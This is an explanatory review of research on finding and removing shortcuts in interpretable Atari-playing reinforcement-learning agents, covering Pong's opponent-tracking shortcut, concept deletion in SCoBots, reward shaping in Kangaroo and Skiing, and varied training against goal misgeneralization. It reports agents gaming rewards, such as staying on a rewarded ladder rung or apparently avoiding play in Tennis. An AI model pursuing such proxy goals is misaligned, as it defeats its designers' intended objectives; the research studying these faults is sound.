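# Removing discovered shortcuts from interpretable agent policies by deleting concepts and editing rules

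## The agents, the Pong shortcut and the aim of a repair

Some game-playing agents choose their moves by rules that a person can read. When such an agent relies on the wrong feature of the game, a person can correct it directly by removing the feature, supplying a better one, or rewriting the rule, and can then check that the agent still plays well. Researchers developed most of the methods for this in 2023 and 2024, largely on Atari video games, and in 2025 and 2026 they ran harder tests of these and competing methods.

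The fault to be repaired is a shortcut, a decision rule that works in training because its cue correlates with the one the designer intended, and that fails when the correlation breaks. A well-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent should reach a coin. The intended cue was the coin's position, but during training the coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents avoided the coin and still headed for the end of the level. For readable agents, the best-studied case is in Pong.

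### Agents, objects and concepts

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), picks one of the available actions, and receives a number (the reward). Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The result is a policy, a function from states to actions or to probabilities over actions. The reward doesn't show why an action was good, so if two features of the game always change together, it gives the agent no grounds for preferring one to the other.

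Pong is a table tennis game with three moving objects, a ball and two paddles. The agent moves the right paddle up or down or keeps it still, and the game's built-in opponent controls the left paddle. When one side misses the ball, the other scores a point, and the first to 21 wins. The agent's total reward for a game therefore lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026).

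A standard pixel-based agent feeds the last few screen images through a neural network. It can play very well, but its policy consists of many numerical weights, and no one can tell from them which feature of the screen produced a move. An object-centric state replaces the images with a list of objects and their properties. In the Atari experiments in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026), each entry holds an object's type, position and velocity, where velocity is the current position minus the previous one. The list usually comes from OCAtari, a tool that reads it from the console's memory, so these agents get nearly perfect positions. An agent working from a camera would need an object detector, whose mistakes would affect the agent's input.

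A concept is a named, human-readable quantity that a policy takes as input, such as the ball's height. A relational concept, such as the vertical distance between paddle and ball, relates two or more objects. A concept bottleneck is a layer through which all information must pass as concepts. Formally, one function *g* turns the input *x* into a vector *c* of concepts, and a second function *f* turns *c* into the output, so that *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Since *f* has no access to *x*, a feature missing from *c* cannot influence the decision unless another concept carries the same information. Most early work on concept bottlenecks concerned image classifiers, where the concepts are attributes of single objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) applied them to Atari games and added relational concepts, because a player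 mostly needs to know where things are relative to one another. The paper calls its agents SCoBots.

A policy with readable inputs is still not readable if *f* is a neural network. But networks are much easier to train than decision trees, so the usual compromise is distillation. The researcher first trains a network (the oracle), then records the action it takes in each of many states and fits a readable policy that predicts those actions. Delfosse and colleagues did this with VIPER, an algorithm that produces decision trees. Because a distilled policy copies behaviour, it reproduces the oracle's shortcuts and may add errors.

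Readable policies come in three main forms. Pong is small enough for a one-line illustration of each:

- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on concepts that ends in an action: *if the ball is more than 4 pixels above the agent's paddle, move up.*
- A program is a piece of ordinary code: `action = UP if ball.y < paddle.y else DOWN` (screen heights count downwards from the top).
- A logic policy is, in the words of TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, "a set of weighted logic rules", for instance `0.9: move_up if above(ball, paddle)`, where the number is the weight the rule carries in the choice of action.

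All three lines describe sound play, but replacing the ball with the opponent's paddle in any of them produces the Pong shortcut.

### How the shortcut came to light

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) described a Pong agent that looked odd before anyone could explain why. The agent played from pixels and beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The paper used an importance map, which highlights the regions of the screen image that most affect the agent's output. While the ball was approaching, the highlighting was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle, with hardly any on the ball. After the agent played its winning shot, the highlighting moved to the ball. The paper concluded that the agent exploited the deterministic nature of the game, which was a reasonable guess but left open what the agent was tracking.

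Delfosse and colleagues followed the tests in the agent's decision tree that led to one decision in Pong and found that the agent was comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. This can win because of how the opponent moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the opponent's program, which moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The opponent's paddle therefore follows the ball with a small delay, and its height is almost the same as the ball's.

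To measure how closely the height of the opponent's paddle follows the ball's, Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how nearly the two heights lie on a straight line, was 99.6%. Spearman's, which does the same for their ranks, was 99.5%. Kendall's, which compares pairs of moments, was 96.4%. Ties aside, this means that in about 98% of pairs, the paddle was higher at the moment when the ball was higher. A skilled agent's rallies could give somewhat different figures, although the opponent follows the same rule in both cases.

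Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a steadier cue and could explain why agents learn to follow it instead. That may well be right for pixel-based agents. It is less obvious for the interpretable agents, whose positions came from OCAtari's reading of the game's memory, and the paper does not compare agents trained with and without flicker. The correlation between the paddle and the ball might be enough on its own, since an agent can collect nearly the same reward by following either.

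The importance maps would not have revealed the shortcut, because they show where the input matters but not how the agent uses it. Delfosse and colleagues also made maps for pixel-based agents, and these highlighted all three moving objects, the ball and both paddles. Anyone looking at them would have concluded that the agents were watching the right things. A sound player would be expected to produce this highlighting, but so could a player that estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

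### NoEnemy and LazyEnemy

One path through one distilled tree is weak evidence of how an agent plays in general, and pixel-based agents have no tree to read. Changing the game so that the suspected cue stops working is a more direct check. Delfosse and colleagues did this with two variants of Pong, both built with HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs.

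In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, so the ball behaves as before and only the cue is gone. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. Blüml and colleagues explain that HackAtari overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value whenever the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed is positive, which means the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent can move again once the agent has hit the ball back. An agent that only lines its paddle up with the opponent's will wait near the height the ball set out from, but a ball hit at an angle arrives at a different height.

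Neither change makes returning the ball harder for a player who watches it. This matters because if an agent fails at a harder game, the difficulty alone may explain the failure. Blüml and colleagues checked the difficulty with people, who practised one of fifteen Atari games and then played both the original and a variant. Average performance rose in thirteen of the games, including LazyEnemy Pong.

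In the original game, Delfosse and colleagues' pixel-based agents scored 16.4 on average, and their unguided readable agents, for which no expert had removed concepts or added a reward, scored 17.2. The human reference score is 14.6, and random play scores −20.7, which means losing nearly every point. On NoEnemy, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, failed in much the same way.

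Blüml and colleagues give the clearest numbers for LazyEnemy. They tested pixel-based agents from six training algorithms, all trained only on the original game. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results from 30 games.

| Training algorithm | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
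| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents collapse. The exception, IMPALA, was also one of the two weakest players of the original game. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training that might explain its relative robustness across games, but they do not test them individually.

In October 2026, Derstroff and colleagues retested NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible, with five training runs per type of agent. Two kinds of object-based agent that received absolute screen coordinates fell from 18 to −20 and from 18 to −19, much as in 2024. Their pixel-based agents, however, scored 17 whether or not the opponent was visible. These agents used the same learning algorithm as the 2024 ones (PPO) but trained for twice as many frames and with different software, and neither paper isolates the cause. So agents that learn Pong from pixels don't always learn the shortcut. Longer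 training alone is unlikely to prevent it, since the PPO agents that collapsed on LazyEnemy had trained for five times as long as those in the retest.

The two variants also test somewhat different things, since an agent might use the ball instead when the opponent disappears but still go wrong when the opponent is visible and standing still. For an object-based agent, NoEnemy also leaves a gap in the input that never occurred in training, and part of the drop in performance may come from that gap. LazyEnemy avoids this problem because every object is present at an ordinary position and only the relation between the positions is new. Where the two disagree, LazyEnemy seems to be better evidence of reliance on the opponent, but running both on the same agents would be better still.

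That has become easy to do. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, and in their version of Pong one extra argument switches on the lazy opponent. They trained agents on the unmodified versions of fifteen games, and performance fell under most of the modifications they tried.

### What a repair has to achieve

A repaired Pong agent should move its paddle based on where the ball is. It should still win the original game and keep winning when the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball.

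The score in the original game cannot show whether a repair has worked, because the unrepaired agents already beat the human reference there, but it can reveal repairs that do damage. For example, an agent that has lost the cue it relied on and learned nothing in its place no longer has the shortcut, but it cannot play Pong either. A good score on a variant is stronger evidence, but only about the correlation which that variant breaks. Checking the first requirement, that the decision rest on the intended cue, requires inspecting the policy itself, which is easier with readable agents. Even then, a tree with no explicit reference to the opponent may contain another concept that carries the same information.

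A repair can also remove too much. The opponent's paddle is a poor guide to where the ball will arrive, but it is useful for deciding where to aim the return, and a human player would use it for that. Hiding the opponent from the agent removes the good use along with the faulty one, so the repaired agent has to be tested to see whether it scores fewer points.

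## Matching the repair to the fault

Removing the opponent's paddle from a Pong agent's inputs makes sense if the agent follows the paddle when it could follow the ball. It would not help an agent that cannot locate the ball, gets more reward for something other than winning points, or never learned to return a shot. These faults can look similar from the outside, because in each case the agent plays in a way its designer did not intend.

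### Four kinds of fault

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish agents that cannot cope with a new situation from agents that cope well but pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, they counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin but still reached the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes a wrongly learned goal from a wrong reward. One agent in the paper had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following a partner that knew the order. When it was paired with a partner that used a wrong order, it kept following, even though it lost reward by doing so. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal. If the reward itself favours the unwanted behaviour, an agent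 that behaves that way has learned what it was rewarded for, and the fault is in the reward.

With readable agents there is one more possibility, which is that the policy has no usable form of the intended cue.

| Fault | Example | Fitting repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: the agent uses a correlated cue although the intended one is available | Following the opponent's paddle in Pong | Delete the concept, rewrite the test or rule that uses it, or train where the correlation breaks | Needed, except after a direct rewrite |
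| Unusable cue: the intended cue is missing, noisy or hard to express | A ball that flickers | Supply a cleaner signal or a relational concept | Needed, unless a person also writes the test that uses it |
| Wrong reward: another goal pays better | Punching monkeys in Kangaroo | Change the reward | Needed, since a reward acts only through training |
| Missing skill: the agent never learned something the goal requires | Never finding the way up in Kangaroo | Practice on easier versions, reward for progress, or a hand-written rule | Needed, unless a person can write the skill down |

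A policy's list of concepts shows whether the intended cue is in the input at all, and its tree or rules show whether the policy tests that cue. Reading the policy does not show whether the reward is wrong, which requires comparing the rewards that the intended and actual behaviours earn in the game. If the unwanted behaviour earns clearly more in training, the reward is at fault. If the two earn about the same and differ only when the game changes, the agent has a shortcut. If the agent fails even in an easy version of the game that requires little beyond a particular skill, it lacks that skill. A person can supply some skills by writing rules, such as one that makes the submarine in the game Seaquest surface for air, but in one robot experiment an edit could not supply a skill that the robot lacked.

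### Pong and the uses of the opponent's paddle

Pong does not fit neatly into one row of the table. Following the opponent is a shortcut because the ball is available, but the ball also flickers, which makes it a noisy cue for an agent that plays from pixels. If this noise is part of the reason the agent follows the opponent, deleting the opponent concept leaves the agent with a cue it had some reason to avoid. The repair should then include a better estimate of the ball's position, such as one based on its recent path.

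It is unclear how much noise it takes. Delfosse and colleagues trained object-based neural networks with deliberate detection errors. The agents missed objects 5% of the time, and each coordinate was shifted by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. They learned about as well as they did without the noise in every game except Kangaroo, so an agent can learn Pong even when its detection of the ball is fairly unreliable. But the noise affected all objects alike, so the experiment does not show what agents do when one cue is noisier than another.

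A cue can also be accurate but hard to use. Derstroff and colleagues described the same objects to their agents either by absolute screen coordinates or by position relative to the player. On altered versions of the games, a transformer (a type of neural network) lost 30% of its performance with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones. A simpler network lost 62% and 7%. Relative coordinates reduced the losses without any concept being deleted, so some failures that look like shortcuts may come from a poor description of the scene.

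Whether the opponent's paddle is an illegitimate cue depends on what the agent is deciding. One test is whether the suspect cue would still help an agent that already knew the intended cue exactly. By this test, an agent that can track the ball should use the opponent's paddle to aim but not to decide where to stand. In CoinRun, by contrast, the end of the level doesn't help the agent find the coin once the coin is visible.

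The test is harder to apply when the intended cue is noisy. When the ball flickers out of a frame, the agent can reasonably use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, as long as the opponent follows the ball. The built-in opponent always does, but a human opponent might not. The designer therefore has to decide which opponents the agent is meant to face, since inspecting the policy cannot show this.

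With Delfosse and colleagues' bottleneck, an expert can remove the opponent altogether or block only the vertical distance between the two paddles, leaving the opponent's position available for other uses. The narrower deletion preserves aiming, but it also leaves the information needed to rebuild the shortcut in the input.

The value of aiming depends on the opponent. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agent wins points against the built-in opponent by hitting the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle. This sends the ball away steeply, and the opponent catches only about 22% of these shots. An agent that plays them reliably has little to gain from watching where the opponent stands, so the broad deletion should do little harm to its play in this game. It would probably do more harm against a stronger opponent.

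### Kangaroo: when another goal pays better

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She can also punch monkeys and collect fruit for points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that fighting monkeys yields scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal in the game's manual.

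Whether this is a fault is debatable. *OCAtari* (2023) describes the object of the game as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the joey, and an agent that spends the game punching monkeys does well on the first part. Rescue is the intended goal because the experts chose it.

Given that choice, no deletion could have repaired the agent. Deleting a concept changes what the agent can base its decisions on, but the reward still determines which decisions training reinforces. An agent that could not see the monkeys would be worse at punching and dodging them, and would have no more reason to climb than before.

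The experts instead added a reward built from the agent's own concepts:

*R* = Σ *α*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is the current value of a relational concept, and *α*ᵢ is a weight the expert chooses, positive to reward the concept and negative to penalise it. Training adds *R* to the game's reward at every step.

The same device can counter a shortcut. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues penalised the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. A beginning agent then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, so it had more successes to learn from. They also report, without giving scores, that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

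For Kangaroo, the extra reward follows the route to the joey. On floors where the way up is to the left, the agent earns reward for every pixel it moves left and loses the same amount for every pixel it moves right. On the other floors, the directions are reversed. Climbing up a pixel earns a fifth as much as moving a pixel toward the way up, and climbing down a pixel loses that same fifth. The reward is closer to a set of directions than to a statement of the goal, so a level with its ladders in other places would need a different one.

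The scores below are averages over three training runs and include only the game's own points. The Skiing row belongs to the next case.

| Game | Random play | Unguided agents | Guided agents | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 52 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

The guided Kangaroo agents completed the intended goal 100% of the time, while the unguided and pixel-based agents did not complete the level. The guided agents' game score also rose, which is odd if punching earns so many more points than climbing. The unguided agents' scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,332, so they had probably not found the best way of punching either.

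The agents may also have lacked a skill. In their HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which leaves an easy climb. People's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. Pixel-based agents trained on the original game fell from 1,838 to 0, and agents trained on the safe version from the start also scored 0. Even with nothing to punch, they never reached the joey, presumably because they never got far enough by trial and error to discover that reaching it is rewarded. Agents did learn to reach the joey when the researchers also started them on a randomly chosen floor. The problem in Kangaroo therefore seems to be both a wrong reward and a missing skill, and the extra reward helps with both because it reinforces climbing and guides agents toward the joey.

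It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the reward, because the guided agents also had fewer concepts and only 8 of the 18 possible actions. The experts had removed every action that combines a punch with a movement, which alone may have made punching less attractive.

### Skiing: when the reward comes too late

In Skiing, the player should pass between pairs of flags on the way down a slope. The game deducts 3 to 7 points at every step for the time elapsed, and scores the flag pairs only at the end of the run. This rewards the right goal, but so late that the agent can hardly tell which of its many moves earned the reward. The unguided agents did worse than random play, and their average and spread matched those of the pixel-based agents to the last digit, which suggests that both kinds had settled on the same simple behaviour.

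There was nothing to delete here either. A good skier needs the distances to the flags, and the guided agent's tree does test them.

Delfosse and colleagues first tried to improve the reward by using only the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the version in their main experiments combines speed with step-to-step progress relative to the flags. The guided agents scored −6,530, which covers 83% of the gap between random play and the human reference. As in Kangaroo, the experts had also pruned the agents' concepts, but here they kept all the actions.

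The first attempt failed because it rewarded the agent for being in a certain place, and an agent can stay in one place indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. A reward function learned from data rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The Kangaroo reward is safer here because pacing back and forth on one floor earns no net reward.

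Rewards written by language models need the same check. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a separate reward for each of four Kangaroo skills. The climbing reward gives 0.1 for any upward movement and has no penalty for downward movement, so an agent trained on it alone could keep collecting reward forever by going up and down the same ladder. The paper uses a higher-level controller to switch between the skills, which may prevent this.

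### Retraining in varied environments

The main alternative to editing the agent is to change the training games so that the shortcut no longer works. In Delfosse and colleagues' HackAtari experiments, pixel-based agents trained on the original Pong scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on the LazyEnemy variant. Agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1 on it. These agents could still see the opponent and use it to aim, and they didn't need to be given readable concepts first.

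*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) applied this repair to a readable agent. Its method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, with no oracle to copy. The task was DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

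The tree solved the task, but when Marton and colleagues read it, they saw that the agent had learned little more than to follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and to avoid lava. As they expected from the tree, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They then retrained it with both in random positions, a technique called domain randomization. The retrained agent avoids walls and lava, identifies the goal and walks into it, and its tree is still readable. They show the trees and the agent's paths but give no success rates, so the example illustrates the repair more than it measures its effect.

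Sometimes a little variation in training is enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where they should collect apples, but should collect shields only while monsters are present. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and switched to apples.

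But this depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In one of their three tasks, a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. With domain randomization, agents in two of the tasks pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the shortcut from the intended goal, while 1% was enough in the third.

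They also prove that this can happen whenever such levels are rare enough. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *α* is the share of informative levels, and *ε* is how far below the best possible average training may stop. If *α* ≤ *ε*, some policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level is still good enough for training to stop.

They instead select levels by regret, the difference between the agent's reward on a level and the highest reward it could have received. Regret is high where the shortcut fails, so training keeps returning to those levels. The strongest version computed regret exactly and worked at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. When the same method estimated regret from the agent's past results, it did worse than plain randomization on the most complex task.

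Varied training can also teach an agent a skill it lacks. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross ten lanes of traffic, one type of agent failed to learn the game when it had to choose an action at every frame. Delfosse and colleagues trained it for 7 million steps with the cars stopped and then for 3 million with normal traffic, and it learned to cross.

A large advantage of this kind of retraining over deletion is that selection by regret does not require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. It does require a training environment that can produce the informative situations, which is now easy for Atari games with tools such as JAXtari but much harder for a robot. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, it also requires a correct reward in the new situations, so it would not have helped with the monkeys, which give the same reward wherever the ladders are. For shortcuts, the approach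 of Marton and colleagues looks better than blind variation. They found the fault by reading the tree, varied the game accordingly, and then read the new tree.

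## Deleting concepts and retraining the agent

The most direct way to stop an agent from using a cue is to remove the cue from its input and retrain the agent. Unlike varied training, this leaves the game unchanged, but someone has to know which cue to remove. Delfosse and colleagues designed their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) so that an expert can delete concepts by name. In Pong, deleting the opponent from the agent's input did not lower its score. In Boxing, where the experts also shortened the list of concepts, the agent's score fell by more than a quarter.

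### From the screen to an action

A SCoBot chooses each move in three steps. An object extractor, ω, turns the latest screen images *s* into a list of objects, Ω. A relation extractor, μ, turns that list into a set of relational concepts, Γ. An action selector, ρ, turns the concepts into an action *a*:

*s* —ω→ Ω —μ→ Γ —ρ→ *a*

Each object in Ω has a class (such as ball, player or enemy), a current and previous position, a size, a colour and, where the game has one, an orientation. In the main experiments ω is OCAtari, so the agents start from nearly perfect object lists.

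The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions, *F*, which the researchers wrote in advance, and does not learn. These functions include the distance between two objects along each axis, their straight-line distance and midpoint, and an object's speed, velocity and colour name. The selector can also receive entries of Ω directly, through a link that bypasses the relations, so it can use basic properties such as the height of a paddle.

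Suppose positions are measured downwards from the top of the screen, with the ball at 100, the opponent's paddle at 101 and the agent's paddle at 120. The distance function gives 20 for the ball and 19 for the opponent's paddle. Both are above the agent's paddle, so either distance is a good reason to move up.

The selector begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Delfosse and colleagues train it with PPO, an algorithm that lets the agent play for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Only the selector learns from the game's reward. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. It lets the tree play, labels the situations the tree reaches with the actions the network would have chosen, adds these examples to the training set, and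 fits the tree again. The tree therefore also learns from situations its own mistakes lead to, which might never occur when the network plays.

Delfosse and colleagues printed part of the unguided Pong tree on a conference poster, and it includes four tests on the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, one on the paddle's own height, and one on the distance to the opponent. But three of the four ball tests have thresholds between 58 and 72 pixels, so they only separate a distant ball from a very distant one. The threshold for the opponent is 8 pixels, half the height of a paddle. The agent seems to have used the ball for a rough idea of the situation and the opponent for the fine positioning that decides whether it returns the shot.

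### Four places to delete

Delfosse and colleagues call the removal of concepts pruning, and an expert can prune at four points.

The expert can drop an object or one of its properties from Ω. A Pong agent, for example, does not need the two score displays or the colour of the ball. The expert can also drop a whole relational function from *F*. The colour function distinguishes edible ghosts from dangerous ones in MsPacman, but it is not useful in Pong. Alternatively, the expert can keep a function and restrict the objects it applies to. In the example above, the distance function would still produce the 20 for the ball but no longer the 19 for the opponent.

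Finally, the expert can remove actions. In the paper's example for Pong, the expert keeps up and down and discards fire, left and right because they have the same effect as doing nothing. But the Atari emulator gives the names RIGHT and LEFT to the moves that take Pong's paddle up and down, so following the example literally would remove the agent's controls. According to the paper's list of removed actions, the experts removed only the two moves that combine a direction with fire. The guided agent kept RIGHT, LEFT, fire and doing nothing.

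With a bar for whatever remains after pruning, the guided agent's decision becomes

*s* —ω→ Ω → Ω̄ —μ→ Γ̄ —ρ→ *a*, with *a* chosen from Ā,

where μ now applies only the remaining functions F̄, each to the objects the expert allows.

The order of the steps determines how much a deletion removes. Deleting the opponent from Ω also removes every relation that would have used it, such as its distance to the ball, its distance to the agent's paddle, and its velocity. Blocking only the distance between the two paddles removes a single number, which a neural network can rebuild in its first layer by subtracting one paddle's height from the other's, since both heights can still reach the selector through the extra link. Deleting the whole opponent may still leave other concepts that act as proxies for its position. The paper describes both ways of repairing Pong, but the repair it reports is deleting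 the whole opponent.

The agent has to be retrained after a deletion, because the old selector's weights were trained with the deleted numbers as inputs. Agents that had no guidance show what would happen without retraining. According to Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, the SCoBots relation extractor fills in zeros for an object it cannot find. When the opponent becomes invisible in NoEnemy, an unguided agent is therefore much like one whose opponent concept an expert has just deleted, and it plays at about the level of random moves. The network had learned to position its paddle using a number that no longer means anything, and nothing in its weights makes it use the ball's position instead.

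### Removing the opponent from Pong

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the selector without it. In the original game, the guided agents scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the unguided ones and 16.4 for the pixel-based agents. The standard deviation between runs was nearly 2 points, so the three kinds of agent played about equally well.

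Each average is over three training runs of 20 million frames. The researchers tested the agents every 500,000 frames, kept the best version from each run, and had it play 20 games from starting conditions that were not used to select it. Three runs is a small sample, but a large loss of skill would still have been visible.

This score is good evidence that Pong does not require the shortcut, since an agent without the opponent's position cannot line its paddle up with the opponent's. The agent can also win points without that information, because its steep returns usually get past the opponent wherever the opponent is.

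An agent has to discover this shot by trial and error, and the paper works out how long that takes. The ball can arrive anywhere within a range of 156 pixels, only six pixels of the paddle produce a steep return, and the opponent misses about 78% of these. For an agent that moves at random, the chance of a winning shot is therefore about

6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 3%

per attempt, or one success in about 33 attempts. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, that comes to about 2,000 steps, close to the 2,230 they measured. This is rare but well within reach of a training run with millions of steps, and an agent needs only the ball and its own paddle to learn from it.

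It is less clear that the steep shot is a change of strategy. Delfosse and colleagues do not count how often guided and unguided agents play it, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* had already described a pixel-based agent that won with a single unreturnable shot. Both kinds of agent may win points the same way and differ mainly in how they get to the ball, which would explain why their scores are so similar.

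### What the altered games can show

The guided agents also succeed on NoEnemy, where the unguided and pixel-based agents fail. This success is nearly guaranteed once they play the original game well, because they never receive the opponent's position, in training or afterwards. NoEnemy changes only the opponent's visibility, so a guided agent receives the same input in both versions and makes the same moves. The paper nevertheless presents the result as the sign that the repair worked.

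The result is still a useful check on the software, because if the guided agents had failed, information about the visible opponent must have been getting into their input. But NoEnemy provides no independent evidence about what the agents learned in place of the shortcut. The main evidence for that is the score of 17.5 in the original game.

LazyEnemy is slightly more demanding, because the opponent starts its next move from a different place and rallies may develop differently. But the agent still gets all the information it had before, so an agent that relies on the ball should do about as well as in the original game, or slightly better if the opponent misses more often. A failure would be more interesting than a success, because it would suggest that the agent had learned something about the opponent's usual movements from the ball alone.

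The same reasoning applies to any deletion. An agent without colour concepts cannot be confused by new colours, and Blüml and colleagues found in 2025 that colour changes had hardly any effect on object-based agents. Changes to gameplay did more harm. SCoBots lost the least performance of all the agents they tested on altered Atari games, 20% overall, with losses of less than 30% in nine of fifteen games and more in the other six. Deleting a concept protects an agent against changes in that concept, but the agent may have learned other shortcuts that no one has looked for.

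### Guided and unguided agents on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained guided and unguided SCoBots on nine Atari games. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. These scores include only the game's own points.

| Game | Pixel-based | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 ± 149 | 5,080 ± 615 | 5,043 ± 730 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 ± 39.1 | 106.6 ± 41.8 | 137.4 ± 24.1 | 160.7 |
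| Boxing | 90.3 ± 3.0 | 97.1 ± 2.2 | 69.0 ± 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 ± 0.2 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 ± 281 | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 4,050 ± 218 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 17.5 ± 1.8 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 ± 47 | 1,055 ± 273 | 2,411 ± 377 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −6,530 ± 3,326 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8.3 |

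The difference between the two SCoBots columns does not isolate the effect of removing shortcuts. Pong is the only one of the nine games in which the experts deleted a concept because they had caught the agent misusing it. In the other games, they removed whatever they considered unimportant for playing well, usually several things at once. In Kangaroo and Skiing, they also added rewards, which probably account for much of the improvement there.

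Even in Pong, the guided agent lost more than the opponent. Colours, orientations, speeds, straight-line distances, midpoints and predicted trajectories were also deleted, along with the two actions mentioned above. Most of these deletions probably matter little in a game with a ball and two paddles. But some could have helped the agent learn, and if so, they may hide a small drop in performance from deleting the opponent. Measuring that drop would require deleting only the opponent from an otherwise unguided agent.

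In Boxing, the expert's deletions made the agent worse. The guided agent kept all 18 actions, but its concepts included little more than the boxers' current positions and the distances between them. Without previous positions, speeds or velocities, it could not tell from its input whether the other boxer was approaching or backing away. It scored 69.0, while the unguided agent, which had all of this information, scored 97.1 out of a maximum of 100. The missing information about movement is the most plausible reason for the gap, though the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the other deletions. The guided agent still beat the human reference by a wide margin, so that comparison alone would not have revealed the damage.

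In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the guided agents more than doubled the unguided score. The experts had removed every relational concept, leaving the agent with only the objects' classes, positions, previous positions and orientations. This is an odd result because relations were the method's main addition to earlier concept bottlenecks. Seaquest has many objects and therefore many relations between them, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant concepts make training harder. The shorter input may have been easier to learn from. Both scores are very low by human standards, and even the guided agents covered only about 12% of the distance between random play and the human reference.

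The guided Tennis agents scored exactly 0 with no variation. Real matches would hardly end level every time, so the agents had probably found a way to avoid playing points, for instance by never serving. The unguided agents averaged 2.4 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so it is hard to say whether the deletions caused this behavior. Guidance made almost no difference in Asterix and Freeway, and the gain in Bowling was small compared with the variation between runs.

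The paper gives one score for each kind of agent in each game and does not specify whether that score is for the network or the distilled tree. The poster reports that both forms can match pixel-based agents. The distinction matters for a repair because a tree that approximates the repaired network poorly may lose the skill that the network kept.

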